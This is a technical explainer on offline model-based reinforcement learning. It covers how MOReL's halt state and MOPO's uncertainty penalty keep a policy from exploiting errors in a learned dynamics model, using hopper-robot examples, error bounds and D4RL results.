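# Dynamics-model disagreement as a halting signal in offline model-based reinforcement learning

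## Why a policy trained in a learned simulator needs a warning signal

Offline reinforcement learning trains a decision rule, or policy, from a fixed dataset of recorded interactions, with no further trials in the environment. The model-based version uses the recordings to build a simulator and then trains the policy inside it. This is attractive in settings such as healthcare and driving, where trial and error is expensive or dangerous. But a simulator built from limited data is wrong in places, and a policy can score well in it by relying on those errors.

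Two concurrent papers proposed related remedies. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) builds several simulators from the same data and ends an imagined episode when their predictions differ too much. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) lets the episode continue but subtracts a penalty from the reward, proportional to an estimate of the simulator's error. Both remedies need a signal that marks a prediction as unreliable when it can't be checked against reality.

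### The hopper as a decision process

A standard test problem is a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page, which documents the current version, lists 11 numbers that describe the robot's state (the height and tilt of the torso, three joint angles and six velocities) and three that control it (the torques at the thigh, leg and foot). At each 0.008-second step, the robot earns 1 point for staying upright plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for effort. The episode ends when the torso sinks to 0.7 metres or tilts by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), or after 1,000 steps.

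In formal terms this is a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states $s$ (here the 11 numbers), a set of actions $a$ (the torques), a distribution $P(s'|s,a)$ over next states, a reward function $r(s,a)$, a distribution of starting states and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim is to maximize the expected discounted return:

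$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2\, r(s_2,a_2) + \cdots\big]$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts a little over a third as much as an immediate one. A hopper that earned 2 points a step forever would have a discounted return of 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200.

Most algorithms work through the value function $Q(s,a)$, the expected discounted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. They estimate it with the Bellman update:

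$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\left[Q(s',a')\right]$$

The algorithm sets the new estimate for a state to the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Updating one estimate from another is called bootstrapping, and it spreads an error in one state's estimate to every state that leads there. The algorithm alternates these updates with small changes to the policy that favour actions with higher $Q$.

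### Learning from recordings alone

In the offline setting, the algorithm has only transitions $(s, a, r, s')$ collected by an earlier policy or mixture of policies. Suppose a mediocre policy produced them by making a hopper shuffle forward almost upright. A better policy would take longer hops at a steeper lean and visit states that the data barely cover. This mismatch between the states in the data and the states the new policy visits is called distribution shift.

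Ordinary reinforcement learning corrects many of these errors as it collects new data. If the algorithm overrates a steep lean, the hopper tries it, falls over, and the fall enters the data. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (He, 2023) points out that the offline setting has no exploration, so the model cannot correct itself this way.

*D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) provides the datasets on which most later papers in the field report results. It includes four main types of dataset for the hopper.

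| Dataset type | Source of the recordings | Hopper transitions |
|---|---|---|
| random | a randomly initialized policy | 1,000,000 |
| medium | a policy whose training stopped early | 1,000,000 |
| medium-replay, or "mixed" | everything recorded during training up to the medium level | 200,920 |
| medium-expert | medium-quality and expert data in equal parts | 2,000,000 |

The dataset types differ in coverage as well as skill. A medium dataset holds a million steps of roughly one gait, while medium-replay is a fifth of the size but contains the failures and half-learned gaits from earlier in training.

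Scores are normalized so that a policy that acts at random gets 0 and an expert gets 100: 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return). The hopper's expert return is 3234.3, and the raw and normalized scores that Fu and colleagues tabulate imply a random return of about −20, so one point equals about 33 units of return. Scores can exceed 100. Behavioral cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, scores 29.0 on the medium data and 111.9 on medium-expert.

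The "real" environment here is itself a physics simulator, so researchers can score policies exactly. They may also be tempted to tune settings against the real score, which someone with only a dataset could not do. Fu and colleagues warn that this practice leads to overoptimistic expectations, and they reserve some tasks for tuning and others for the final test.

Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) report in *Minari* that D4RL is still the default benchmark, although its original data depends on software that nobody maintains. Minari, their library of reinforcement learning datasets, has its own hopper data, with different reference policies. Behavioral cloning scores 94.5 on Minari's medium hopper dataset, so Minari scores are not directly comparable with D4RL scores.

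### From recordings to imagined experience

Model-based methods start by fitting a dynamics model, a neural network that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state, and often the reward too. This is supervised learning, with the recorded next states as the targets. The network usually outputs a mean and a variance for each component of the next state, and training raises the probability it assigns to the recorded outcomes.

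The policy and the model then generate a rollout together. From some starting state, the policy picks an action, the model predicts the next state, and the process repeats from there. A reinforcement learning algorithm treats these imagined transitions as experience and improves the policy on them. The improved policy visits different states, so the algorithm generates new rollouts and repeats the cycle.

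Each prediction in a rollout is the input to the next, so errors compound and rollout length matters a great deal. One option is to simulate whole episodes from the initial state. Kidambi and colleagues use such long rollouts, though they cut the planning horizon for the hopper from 1,000 steps to 400 or 500, as was customary in model-based work.

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduces the other option, model-based policy optimization (MBPO). MBPO draws states at random from the real data and rolls the current policy forward in the model for only $k$ steps from each, so many short rollouts replace a few long episodes. It was built for online learning, where the hopper keeps acting and the new data improve the model. Yu and colleagues run it offline by keeping the dataset fixed and training the policy on a mixture of recorded and simulated transitions.

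Janner and colleagues bound the gap between imagined and true return. Let $\epsilon$ be the model's error per step, measured as total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and reality assign to any event), and let $r_{\max}$ be the largest possible reward. If we ignore the terms for how far the policy has moved from the one that gathered the data, the gap is at most $2\gamma r_{\max}\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ for full rollouts and $2 r_{\max} k\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ for branches of $k$ steps. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound for full rollouts is 198 $r_{\max}$, which is nearly useless because no return can exceed 100 $r_{\max}$. For five-step branches, the bound is 10 $r_{\max}$.

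Experiments support short rollouts better than the algebra does. With the policy terms restored, a cautious version of the branched bound is tightest at $k = 0$, which means not using the model at all. On the hopper, however, Janner and colleagues got their best results by increasing $k$ from 1 to 15 during training, and even single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for effective learning. These experiments were online, with new data arriving throughout, so model errors presumably do more harm offline.

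Short branches stop before the consequences of an action have played out, so the algorithm has to rely on its value estimate at the last imagined state for the rest. This is a drawback even when the model is perfect.

### How one wrong prediction attracts a policy

Model exploitation occurs when a policy scores well in the learned model by using the model's errors, but scores badly in reality. A wrong prediction about a single move can be enough, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that steady hopping earns 2 points a step, for a total value of 200 at $\gamma = 0.99$, and that the model predicts this correctly. In one leaning state, the hopper could also lunge. In reality, a lunge from there tips the torso past its limit, so the hopper earns at most 3 points and the episode ends. The recordings contain no such lunge. The model extrapolates and predicts that the torso recovers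 and the hopper returns to the same lean at higher speed, ready to lunge again for 3 points a step. The predicted value of lunging is therefore 3/(1 − 0.99) = 300.

The policy learns to lunge because lunging appears to be worth 300, compared with 200 for hopping on. The Bellman update then carries the error back to earlier states. Ten steps before the leaning state, heading for it appears to be worth about 290, compared with 200 for hopping on. It is actually worth about 22. A single wrong prediction, in a state the original hopper may never have entered, has changed what the policy does in every state from which it can reach that one.

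The opposite error would have done far less harm. If the model had wrongly predicted a fall, the policy would have avoided the lunge and missed only the reward the lunge might have earned. Optimization favors actions whose values the model overestimates, so the model gives inflated values for the actions the policy ends up choosing, even if its errors average to zero over all actions.

Kidambi and colleagues looked for this effect directly. For four simulated robots, including the hopper, they took a million steps of data from a partially trained policy, fitted a dynamics model, and optimized a policy in it with and without MOReL's halting rule. Learning without the rule was highly unstable, and on three of the four robots the policy's real performance could drop quickly after a few hundred updates. With the rule, performance improved almost steadily. They interpreted the decline as over-exploitation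 of the model, which fits the pattern, though learning curves alone cannot show which predictions caused it.

Before it declined, however, the unguarded policy in the same experiment often did as well as the best model-free offline methods of the time. Yu and colleagues likewise found that MBPO, run offline without any penalty, substantially outperformed a standard model-free algorithm. Janner and colleagues found that a hopper policy trained on short rollouts had closely matching returns in the model and in reality, and concluded that it might not be exploiting the model at all. Exploitation is therefore not inevitable, but someone with only a dataset cannot tell when it has begun. Kidambi and colleagues could plot the decline because they could test the policy in the real environment. Without that environment, they would have seen only the imagined return, which training raises whether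 or not the policy is exploiting the model.

### Ensembles and the two kinds of uncertainty

A usable warning has to come from the data and the models alone. It usually comes from an ensemble, a set of networks that learn the same task from the same recordings but start from different random weights. Kidambi and colleagues trained four networks and also varied the order in which each one went through the data. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, found five networks sufficient. They gave each network its own bootstrap sample, a dataset of the original size drawn from the recordings with replacement.

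Near the data, the members tend to agree because training pushes them all towards the same recorded answers. Away from the data, they have no recorded answers to fit, so each extrapolates in a way that depends on its starting weights and training sample. For an ordinary hop, four members might predict a torso tilt of 0.04, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.04 radians. For the lunge, they might predict 0.08, 0.15, 0.24 and 0.31, which means two predict an upright hopper and two predict a fallen one. This spread is the disagreement, and it can be computed without knowing the right answer. It is only a proxy for error, since networks with the same design and data can also agree on a wrong answer.

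Disagreement should detect epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and, as Chua and colleagues put it, should vanish in the limit of infinite data. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment itself, and more data does not reduce it. If the hopper's track had a slippery patch where one landing in three skidded, members trained on a large dataset would all predict the same wide spread of outcomes, and their means would coincide. At the lunge, each member might predict a narrow spread, but their means would differ.

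The variance that a single network predicts is not a reliable substitute for an ensemble. Training fits that variance to the scatter in the recorded outcomes, so it measures aleatoric uncertainty, and Chua and colleagues warn that its value is arbitrary for inputs unlike the training data. The predicted variance for the lunge could as easily be low as high. It is hard to judge from the standard benchmark, D4RL, how well a warning signal separates aleatoric uncertainty from uncertainty due to missing data in practice, because, according to Fu and colleagues, D4RL does not explore randomness in the environment in depth.

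## The halt state in MOReL

MOReL uses disagreement among its dynamics models to classify state-action pairs as known or unknown. Any rollout that takes an unknown pair moves to HALT, an artificial state with a low reward and no exit. The policy then trains in this modified simulator as if it were the real environment. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes MOReL as the canonical method of its type, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the halt state alongside MOPO's penalty as one of the usual remedies.

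Kidambi and colleagues proved their theorem for an idealized version of MOReL, in which the model is guaranteed to be accurate on the known state-action pairs. They ran their experiments with a practical version, which measures only how much four networks disagree.

### Known and unknown pairs

The idealized version starts from an unknown state-action detector. Let $P(\cdot|s,a)$ be the true distribution over next states, $\hat P(\cdot|s,a)$ the learned one, and $D_{TV}$ the total variation distance between them. For a chosen tolerance $\alpha$, the detector is

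$$U^{\alpha}(s,a) = \begin{cases} \text{FALSE (known)} & \text{if the data guarantee } D_{TV}\big(\hat P(\cdot|s,a), P(\cdot|s,a)\big) \le \alpha \\ \text{TRUE (unknown)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, if the model gives a 5% chance that a known move ends in a fall, the true chance lies between 4% and 6%.

A state-action pair counts as known only if the data can guarantee that the model predicts its outcome accurately. If a model predicted the hopper's lunge correctly by luck, the lunge would still be unknown. According to Kidambi and colleagues, the known region can be enlarged by more recordings close to the pair and by a representation that generalizes well, such as one based on physics.

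The pessimistic MDP is the learned model with one extra state, HALT, and the following dynamics:

$$\hat P_p(\cdot|s,a) = \begin{cases} \hat P(\cdot|s,a) & \text{for a known pair outside HALT} \\ \text{HALT with certainty} & \text{in every other case} \end{cases}$$

HALT is absorbing, meaning every action taken there leads back to it. Rewards elsewhere are unchanged, but HALT gives a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step, so its value is $-\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. In the invented hopper example, the model wrongly valued the lunge at 300 and correctly valued steady hopping at 200. With $\kappa = 3$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, a lunge flagged by the detector earns 3 points and then leads to HALT, which is worth −300. The lunge's value in the pessimistic MDP is 3 − 0.99 × 300 = −294, whether or not it would work in reality, so the policy keeps hopping.

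The size of $\kappa$ matters because the policy can choose actions that lead to HALT. Suppose every step of a task gives a reward of −1, so that continuing forever has a value of −100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. If the reward in HALT were 0, HALT would have the highest value of any state in the simulator, and the policy would learn to seek out unknown state-action pairs. The theorem therefore sets $\kappa = R_{\max}$, where every reward lies between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, so that no real state can have a lower value than HALT.

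### The same split in E3 and R-MAX

The idea of splitting a model into known and unknown parts comes from earlier work on exploration. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) introduced E3 (Explicit Explore or Exploit), an online algorithm for environments with a finite number of states. A state becomes known once E3 has tried every action there often enough to estimate the outcomes accurately. E3 then builds a partial model in which transitions between known states keep their estimated probabilities, and every other transition leads to a single absorbing state with reward 0.

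Kearns and Singh assume that rewards are never negative, so a policy's return in the partial model cannot exceed its return in the real environment, apart from estimation error. MOReL relies on the same kind of lower bound. E3 also builds a second version of the partial model, in which the absorbing state gives the maximum reward and every known state gives none, so the best policy there leaves the known states as quickly as possible. If the best policy in the first version achieves a nearly optimal return, E3 uses it. Otherwise, E3 runs the exploring policy from the second version to collect data. Kearns and Singh proved that one of the two policies must work, because an optimal policy either gets nearly all its return inside the known states or has a substantial chance of leaving them.

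R-MAX (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) merges the two copies. It starts with a model in which every action in every state gives the maximum reward and leads to a fictitious state that also gives the maximum reward forever. Once the algorithm has enough observations of an action, it replaces that action's fictitious outcome with the observed frequencies. It always follows the best policy in the current model, which either performs well in reality or soon leads the algorithm to something unknown, from which it learns.

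| Construction | Reward in the absorbing state | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| E3, exploiting copy | 0, with no negative rewards elsewhere | stays in known states unless leaving costs little |
| E3, exploring copy | maximum, with 0 everywhere else | leaves known states quickly |
| R-MAX | maximum | explores wherever exploring might pay |
| MOReL | $-\kappa$ | avoids unknown pairs |

The optimistic versions depend on new data to correct the inflated reward. An offline algorithm collects none, so the inflated reward would stay in its model. Kidambi and colleagues credit E3 and R-MAX with the partition but note that neither used it to encourage pessimism.

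MOReL also could not use visit counts to detect unknown states. The hopper's state consists of 11 real numbers, so practically no state occurs twice, and a detector based on counts would label almost everything unknown. MOReL's detector is based on the model's accuracy instead, so the known region can include states that resemble the recorded ones.

### How far imagined value can stray from true value

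Theorem 1 in the MOReL paper compares a policy's return in the pessimistic MDP, $J(\pi, \hat{\mathcal M}_p)$, with its return in reality, $J(\pi, \mathcal M)$. It holds for every policy, including bad ones, and it bounds the difference in both directions:

$$J(\pi, \hat{\mathcal M}_p) \le J(\pi, \mathcal M) + E_{\text{start}} + E_{\text{model}}$$

$$J(\pi, \hat{\mathcal M}_p) \ge J(\pi, \mathcal M) - E_{\text{start}} - E_{\text{model}} - E_{\text{halt}}$$

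The three error terms are

$$E_{\text{start}} = \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma} D_{TV}(\rho_0, \hat\rho_0), \qquad E_{\text{model}} = \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha, \qquad E_{\text{halt}} = \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T^{\pi}_{\mathcal U}}\big]$$

$E_{\text{start}}$ accounts for the difference between the true distribution of starting states, $\rho_0$, and the one estimated from the data, $\hat\rho_0$. $E_{\text{model}}$ accounts for the model's errors inside the known region, each at most $\alpha$.

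$E_{\text{halt}}$ accounts for the return lost by halting at unknown state-action pairs. It depends on the hitting time $T^{\pi}_{\mathcal U}$, the step at which the policy, running in the real environment, first reaches a pair in the unknown set $\mathcal U$. If the policy never reaches one, the hitting time is infinite and the term is zero. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, $E_{\text{halt}}$ is about 73 for a policy that always first reaches an unknown pair at step 100, and about 1.3 for one that always does so at step 500.

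The upper inequality protects against model exploitation, and it does not contain $E_{\text{halt}}$. A policy's value in the pessimistic MDP can be much lower than its true value, because the policy may enter unknown states and gets no credit for what happens there. Any overestimate is limited to the error terms for the start-state distribution and the learned model.

The proof goes through an intermediate MDP that sends unknown pairs to HALT, as MOReL does, but follows the true dynamics everywhere else.

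The pessimistic MDP and this intermediate one differ only in their starting states and in their dynamics on known pairs. To bound the gap between them, the proof runs the same policy in both and links the random draws so that the two episodes coincide as often as possible, a technique called coupling. While the episodes agree, their next-state distributions overlap by at least $1-\alpha$, so they can stay together for another step with at least that probability. The chance that they have separated by step $t$ is therefore at most $1-(1-\alpha)^t \le \alpha t$. Each step after separation can change the reward by at most $2R_{\max}$. Summing $\gamma^t \cdot \alpha t \cdot 2R_{\max}$ over all steps gives exactly $E_{\text{model}}$.

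The intermediate MDP and the real environment are identical until the policy takes an unknown state-action pair. From then on, the intermediate MDP gives the lowest possible reward at every step. The policy's return there is therefore never higher than in the real environment, and it is lower by at most $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, discounted back from the hitting time.

Applying the theorem to both the trained policy and any comparison policy shows that the trained policy falls short of the other by at most $2E_{\text{start}} + 2E_{\text{model}}$ plus the comparison policy's own $E_{\text{halt}}$ and an allowance for imperfect optimization. The guarantee is therefore strongest against policies that stay within the known state-action pairs and weaker against those that leave them early. An obvious comparison is the policy that produced the recordings. Kidambi and colleagues showed that with enough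 independent episodes, all of that policy's state-action pairs become known, and MOReL then does at least about as well as that policy. The number of episodes required depends on how often the recording policy visits its rarest state-action pair, a quantity that is meaningful for a finite set of states but not for the continuous states of a robot.

### Putting numbers into the bound

$E_{\text{model}}$ has the same form as Janner and colleagues' bound for full rollouts, so with $\gamma = 0.99$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and a tolerance of $\alpha = 0.01$ it again comes to 198. Returns here lie between −100 and 100, so the bound allows a policy that looks excellent in the pessimistic MDP to be close to the worst possible one in the real environment. With $\alpha = 0.0001$ the term drops to about 2, which would be a useful guarantee, but the model's probabilities would have to be accurate to within one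 part in 10,000 at every known state-action pair.

Some of this looseness comes from the algebra. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) point out that the usual derivation lets errors add up without limit. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the estimate $\alpha t$ gives a 200% chance of separation after 200 steps, while the exact expression $1-(1-\alpha)^t$ gives 87%. Their corrected bound is about 99.5 in this example. The MOReL proof contains the same expression one line before its final simplification, so it would also have given 99.5 without that last step. The correction hardly matters at $\alpha = 0.0001$.

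Lobel and Parr's bound can't be tightened without extra assumptions, because they also constructed a case that reaches it exactly. In their example, a state in the real environment gives a reward of 1 at every step forever and has a value of 100. The model wrongly includes a 1% chance per step of moving from it to a state that gives no reward, which lowers its estimated value to about 50. Small errors in the same direction can therefore halve a long-run value. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvement has to come from how the model is trained, not from tighter analysis of the gap.

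### What no offline algorithm can recover

More data of the same kind shrinks $E_{\text{start}}$ and lets the user choose a smaller $\alpha$. It does nothing about places the recordings never reach. In the limit of infinite data and perfect optimization, what remains of MOReL's shortfall against the optimal policy $\pi^*$ is that policy's $E_{\text{halt}}$. To compare this with other work, Kidambi and colleagues bound it by

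$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; d^{\pi^*}(\mathcal U)$$

where $d^{\pi^*}(\mathcal U)$ is the discounted share of its time that the optimal policy spends on unknown pairs.

Proposition 4 shows that offline methods other than MOReL can also incur a loss of this kind. Its proof uses a corridor of states, about 46 steps long at $\gamma = 0.99$, with a reward only at the far end. Each state offers three actions, and the optimal policy goes straight to the reward. The recorded data contain only a step forward out of the first state, a step back from the second, and the reward itself. Most episodes start at the reward, but a few start at the beginning of the corridor, where a learned policy must choose actions in states the data don't cover. For any rule it uses to choose them, some labelling of the actions makes the walk take at least 10,000 steps on average, by which time discounting has made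 the reward negligible.

If the optimal policy spends a share $\epsilon$ of its discounted time off the data, the proposition states that any offline algorithm can be made to lose at least

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{4(1-\gamma)^2} \cdot \frac{\epsilon}{\log\frac{1}{1-\gamma}}$$

The paper calls MOReL minimax optimal up to log factors. An algorithm is minimax optimal if no other algorithm has a better worst case across problems. MOReL's upper bound and the universal lower bound both grow in proportion to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, and differ by a constant and a logarithm. That difference matters in practice. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the lower bound is about half a point and MOReL's upper bound is 20 points, which is 37 times larger.

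These figures are accurate to an order of magnitude at best, because the constants in the proof are loose. In the corridor at $\gamma = 0.99$, the optimal policy spends about $8\epsilon$ off the data, whereas the proposition requires $\epsilon$. The proposition still shows that some loss is unavoidable in the worst case if good behaviour passes through parts of the environment that the data doesn't cover. It doesn't show that MOReL is the best algorithm on ordinary problems, where generalizing from nearby data may give useful information about those parts.

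### From guaranteed accuracy to disagreement

Nobody can compute the idealized detector for a robot, since it requires a guarantee about the true dynamics. The practical version trains four networks $f_1, \dots, f_4$, each of which predicts the change from the current state to the next one. It then takes the largest distance between any two of their mean predictions:

$$\text{disc}(s,a) = \max_{i,j} \lVert f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a) \rVert_2$$

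A pair is unknown if this number exceeds a threshold, which the user sets based on the disagreement on the recorded data. In the earlier example, the four networks' predicted torso tilts differed by at most 0.01 radians after an ordinary hop and by up to 0.23 radians after the lunge. Taking the maximum over the six possible pairings of networks makes the detector conservative, since a single outlying prediction is enough to trigger it.

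When a rollout reaches an unknown state-action pair, the program ends the rollout and assigns a single large negative reward. For the hopper, this reward is 50 points below the lowest in the dataset. Kidambi and colleagues call this a truncation, but it is a termination in the terminology of Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, uses "termination" for an ending with no future reward and "truncation" only for a cut after which the algorithm still bootstraps from the last state.

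MOReL trains the policy with natural policy gradient. The algorithm simulates a batch of episodes, estimates how small changes to the policy's parameters would affect the return, and then updates the parameters, limiting how much the action probabilities can change. Training the hopper policy took 500 updates, each using 50 simulated episodes. Each episode ran for 400 steps unless the detector or a fall ended it sooner.

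The proof's comparison involving HALT still holds under these substitutions, because it works for any set of flagged pairs, whether or not the model is unreliable there, as long as halting is worse than anything that could happen in reality. The other comparison, on known pairs, requires a value for $\alpha$, which disagreement does not supply. Four networks that agree may all be wrong, and how often that happens has to be measured.

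Total variation distance is also a poor fit for this kind of robot. The simulated hopper is essentially deterministic, so a given state and action lead to one next state. A network that predicts a bell curve around that state, however narrow, is at the maximum distance of 1 from the truth because it gives the exact outcome a probability of zero. Under a strict reading of the definition, every state-action pair would be unknown for any $\alpha$ below 1. The networks can still be very useful, since a torso angle that is off by a thousandth of a radian rarely matters, but the distance used in the theorem is 1 however small the error is.

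*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) brings the theory closer to the program. It replaces the guarantee of accuracy with the largest disagreement among all models that fit the data about as well as the best one. If "about as well" is defined suitably, the true dynamics are very probably among these models, so if they all agree on a state-action pair, they must be close to the truth there. The error in the resulting guarantee shrinks with the fourth root of the number of recorded transitions, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. The guarantee also assumes finitely many states and actions, and recordings that cover the comparison policy. But four networks are a very small sample of the plausible models, and their agreement does not limit how far the others differ.

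The single penalty also weakens the other half of the proof. In the invented task where every step gives a reward of −1, carrying on is worth −100, so a one-off penalty of 51 would make halting attractive again. The hopper avoids this problem because moving forward earns positive rewards, so ending early is already a loss. Kidambi and colleagues found that the size of the penalty was not crucial on their tasks, provided it was not a bonus. Kearns and Singh also assumed that ending early is a loss when they gave their absorbing state a reward of 0. Some recent work has returned to that choice, including *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which stops rollouts with a different reliability score and sets the value of everything beyond the stop to zero.

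The guarantee of matching the policy that produced the dataset also may not hold in practice. It requires all of that policy's state-action pairs to be known, but the practical threshold may lie below the highest disagreement in the dataset, in which case the detector flags some of the recorded pairs as unknown.

### Results

Kidambi and colleagues tested the practical version on four simulated robots: a hopper, a four-legged ant, a two-legged walker and a two-legged runner called the half-cheetah. They used five datasets per robot, each a million steps long. One came entirely from a partly trained policy. The other four mixed 40% from that policy, 40% from a noisier copy of it and 20% from random behaviour.

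MOReL had the highest average return in 12 of the 20 settings, while the next best method led in 5. MOReL led in all ten settings for the hopper and the ant, in two of five for the walker, and in none for the half-cheetah, where it trailed the best earlier result by 3 to 8%. On the hopper, MOReL's average returns ranged from 3,535 to 3,724, against 2,097 to 2,892 for the best earlier method on each dataset. The partly trained hopper policy that MOReL learned from earned about 1,200, roughly a third of MOReL's return.

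The earlier methods' scores came from a paper that used settings tuned separately for each random seed, which favoured those methods. But Kidambi and colleagues chose MOReL's settings by running policies in the real environment, which favoured MOReL and is the practice that Fu and colleagues warn against. The policy never trained on those runs, and competing papers chose settings in much the same way, but the scores show only what MOReL can achieve with well-chosen settings.

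A further experiment varied the quality of the recordings and kept their number fixed. The table gives average returns over five seeds.

| Robot | Partly trained policy itself | MOReL, data from a random policy | MOReL, data from the partly trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,202 | 2,354 | 3,642 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,206 | 2,698 | 6,028 |
| Walker | 1,439 | 1,290 | 3,709 |
| Ant | 1,241 | 1,001 | 3,663 |

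Data from the partly trained policy gave much better results than random data on every robot. This is expected given the halting term, since good gaits pass through states that a robot acting at random seldom visits. But the hopper's random data contained no competent hopping, and MOReL still used it to produce a policy nearly twice as good as the partly trained one. MOReL is restricted to familiar state-action pairs, but it can combine them into behaviour that no recorded episode contains.

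Kidambi and colleagues also plotted each policy's value in the pessimistic MDP against its value in the real environment as training went on, using the data from the partly trained policies. The two curves rose together, and the pessimistic value never substantially exceeded the true one. This agrees with the direction of the theorem's upper inequality, but the theorem allows so much error at any realistic $\alpha$ that it can hardly explain why the curves matched so closely. The close match is an empirical finding about these robots and thresholds, and on the hopper a much looser threshold pushed the value in the model above the real one.

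## The penalized reward in MOPO

MOPO's reward penalty serves the same purpose as MOReL's halt state. If the penalty is large enough, a policy's return in the altered simulator is never higher than its return in the real environment. Yu and colleagues prove this for an ideal penalty that is at least as large as the model's true error. Their implementation instead uses a quantity computed from the variances that the networks predict, and some later texts describe this quantity incorrectly.

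### From one wrong step to a wrong return

The derivation begins with the cost of a single wrong prediction. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the return that policy $\pi$ really earns from state $s$ onwards, and define

$$G(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat P(\cdot|s,a)}\big[V^\pi(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot|s,a)}\big[V^\pi(s')\big]$$

$G$ is the amount by which the predicted next state is better than the actual one, with both judged by their true values. The telescoping lemma, which Yu and colleagues adapt from earlier work, turns these one-step errors into the error in the whole return:

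$$J(\pi,\hat{\mathcal M}) - J(\pi,\mathcal M) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat P}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, G(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $\hat{\mathcal M}$ is the learned model without any penalty, and the expectation is over rollouts in that model.

To prove the lemma, let $W_j$ be the expected return of an episode that follows the model for its first $j$ steps and the real environment from then on. $W_0$ is the true return, and as $j$ grows $W_j$ approaches the return in the model. Going from $W_j$ to $W_{j+1}$ changes the source of only one transition, so the expected return changes by $\gamma^{j+1}\,\mathbb{E}[G(s_j,a_j)]$. Summing these changes over all $j$ cancels the intermediate terms and gives the lemma.

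The invented lunge illustrates the lemma. A hopper that lunges from the leaning state earns 3 points and falls, so under a lunging policy the leaning state has value 3 and the fallen state has value 0. The model wrongly predicts that the hopper returns to the leaning state, so $G = 3 - 0 = 3$ at every imagined step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the lemma gives an error of 0.99 × 3/(1 − 0.99) = 297, which is exactly the difference between the imagined value of 300 and the true value of 3.

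### Replacing the unknown value function

Nobody can compute $G$ from a dataset because it depends on the policy's true value function, so Yu and colleagues bound it by the largest it could be under any plausible value function. The set of functions considered plausible determines which distance between the true and learned dynamics appears in the bound.

If rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, every true value lies between 0 and $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and

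$$|G(s,a)| \le \frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\, D_{TV}\big(\hat P(\cdot|s,a), P(\cdot|s,a)\big)$$

If rewards can be as low as $-r_{\max}$, the range of possible values doubles and so does the bound, although the paper omits this factor of 2. The assumption is mild, but as in MOReL's theorem, total variation distance doesn't measure how far apart two outcomes are.

The Wasserstein distance takes that gap into account. It is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. When both the model and reality are deterministic, it is simply the distance between the predicted and actual next states. It gives a bound if the value function is Lipschitz, meaning that its value changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between states:

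$$|G(s,a)| \le L\, W_1\big(\hat P(\cdot|s,a), P(\cdot|s,a)\big)$$

With $L = 100$ points per radian, a prediction error of 0.001 radians changes the value by at most 0.1 points. Yu and colleagues prefer total variation unless the user has prior knowledge of the task, because users generally cannot verify the Lipschitz assumption. The assumption is false for the hopper, because the episode ends when the torso tilts by 0.2 radians. Two almost identical states on either side of that limit can therefore differ in value by nearly the whole value of steady hopping.

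### The ideal penalty and its guarantee

Both bounds have the form $|G| \le c\,d$, where $d$ is the chosen distance and $c$ is either $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ or $L$. An admissible error estimator is a function $u(s,a)$ that is at least as large as $d$ for every state-action pair. Given one, MOPO replaces the reward with

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda u(s,a), \qquad \lambda = \gamma c$$

The penalty $\lambda u$ is at least $\gamma|G|$ at every step, so by the lemma it removes at least as much return as the model's errors can add. In the lunge example, the smallest sufficient penalty is 0.99 × 3 = 2.97. Each imagined lunge then has a penalized reward of 0.03, and lunging forever has a return of 3, which is its true value.

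Let $\tilde{\mathcal M}$ be the model with this penalized reward, and let $\hat\pi$ be the best policy in it. Let $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ be the expected discounted sum of $u$ along the rollouts of policy $\pi$ in the model. Theorem 4.4 states that for every policy $\pi$,

$$J(\hat\pi,\mathcal M) \ge J(\pi,\mathcal M) - 2\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$$

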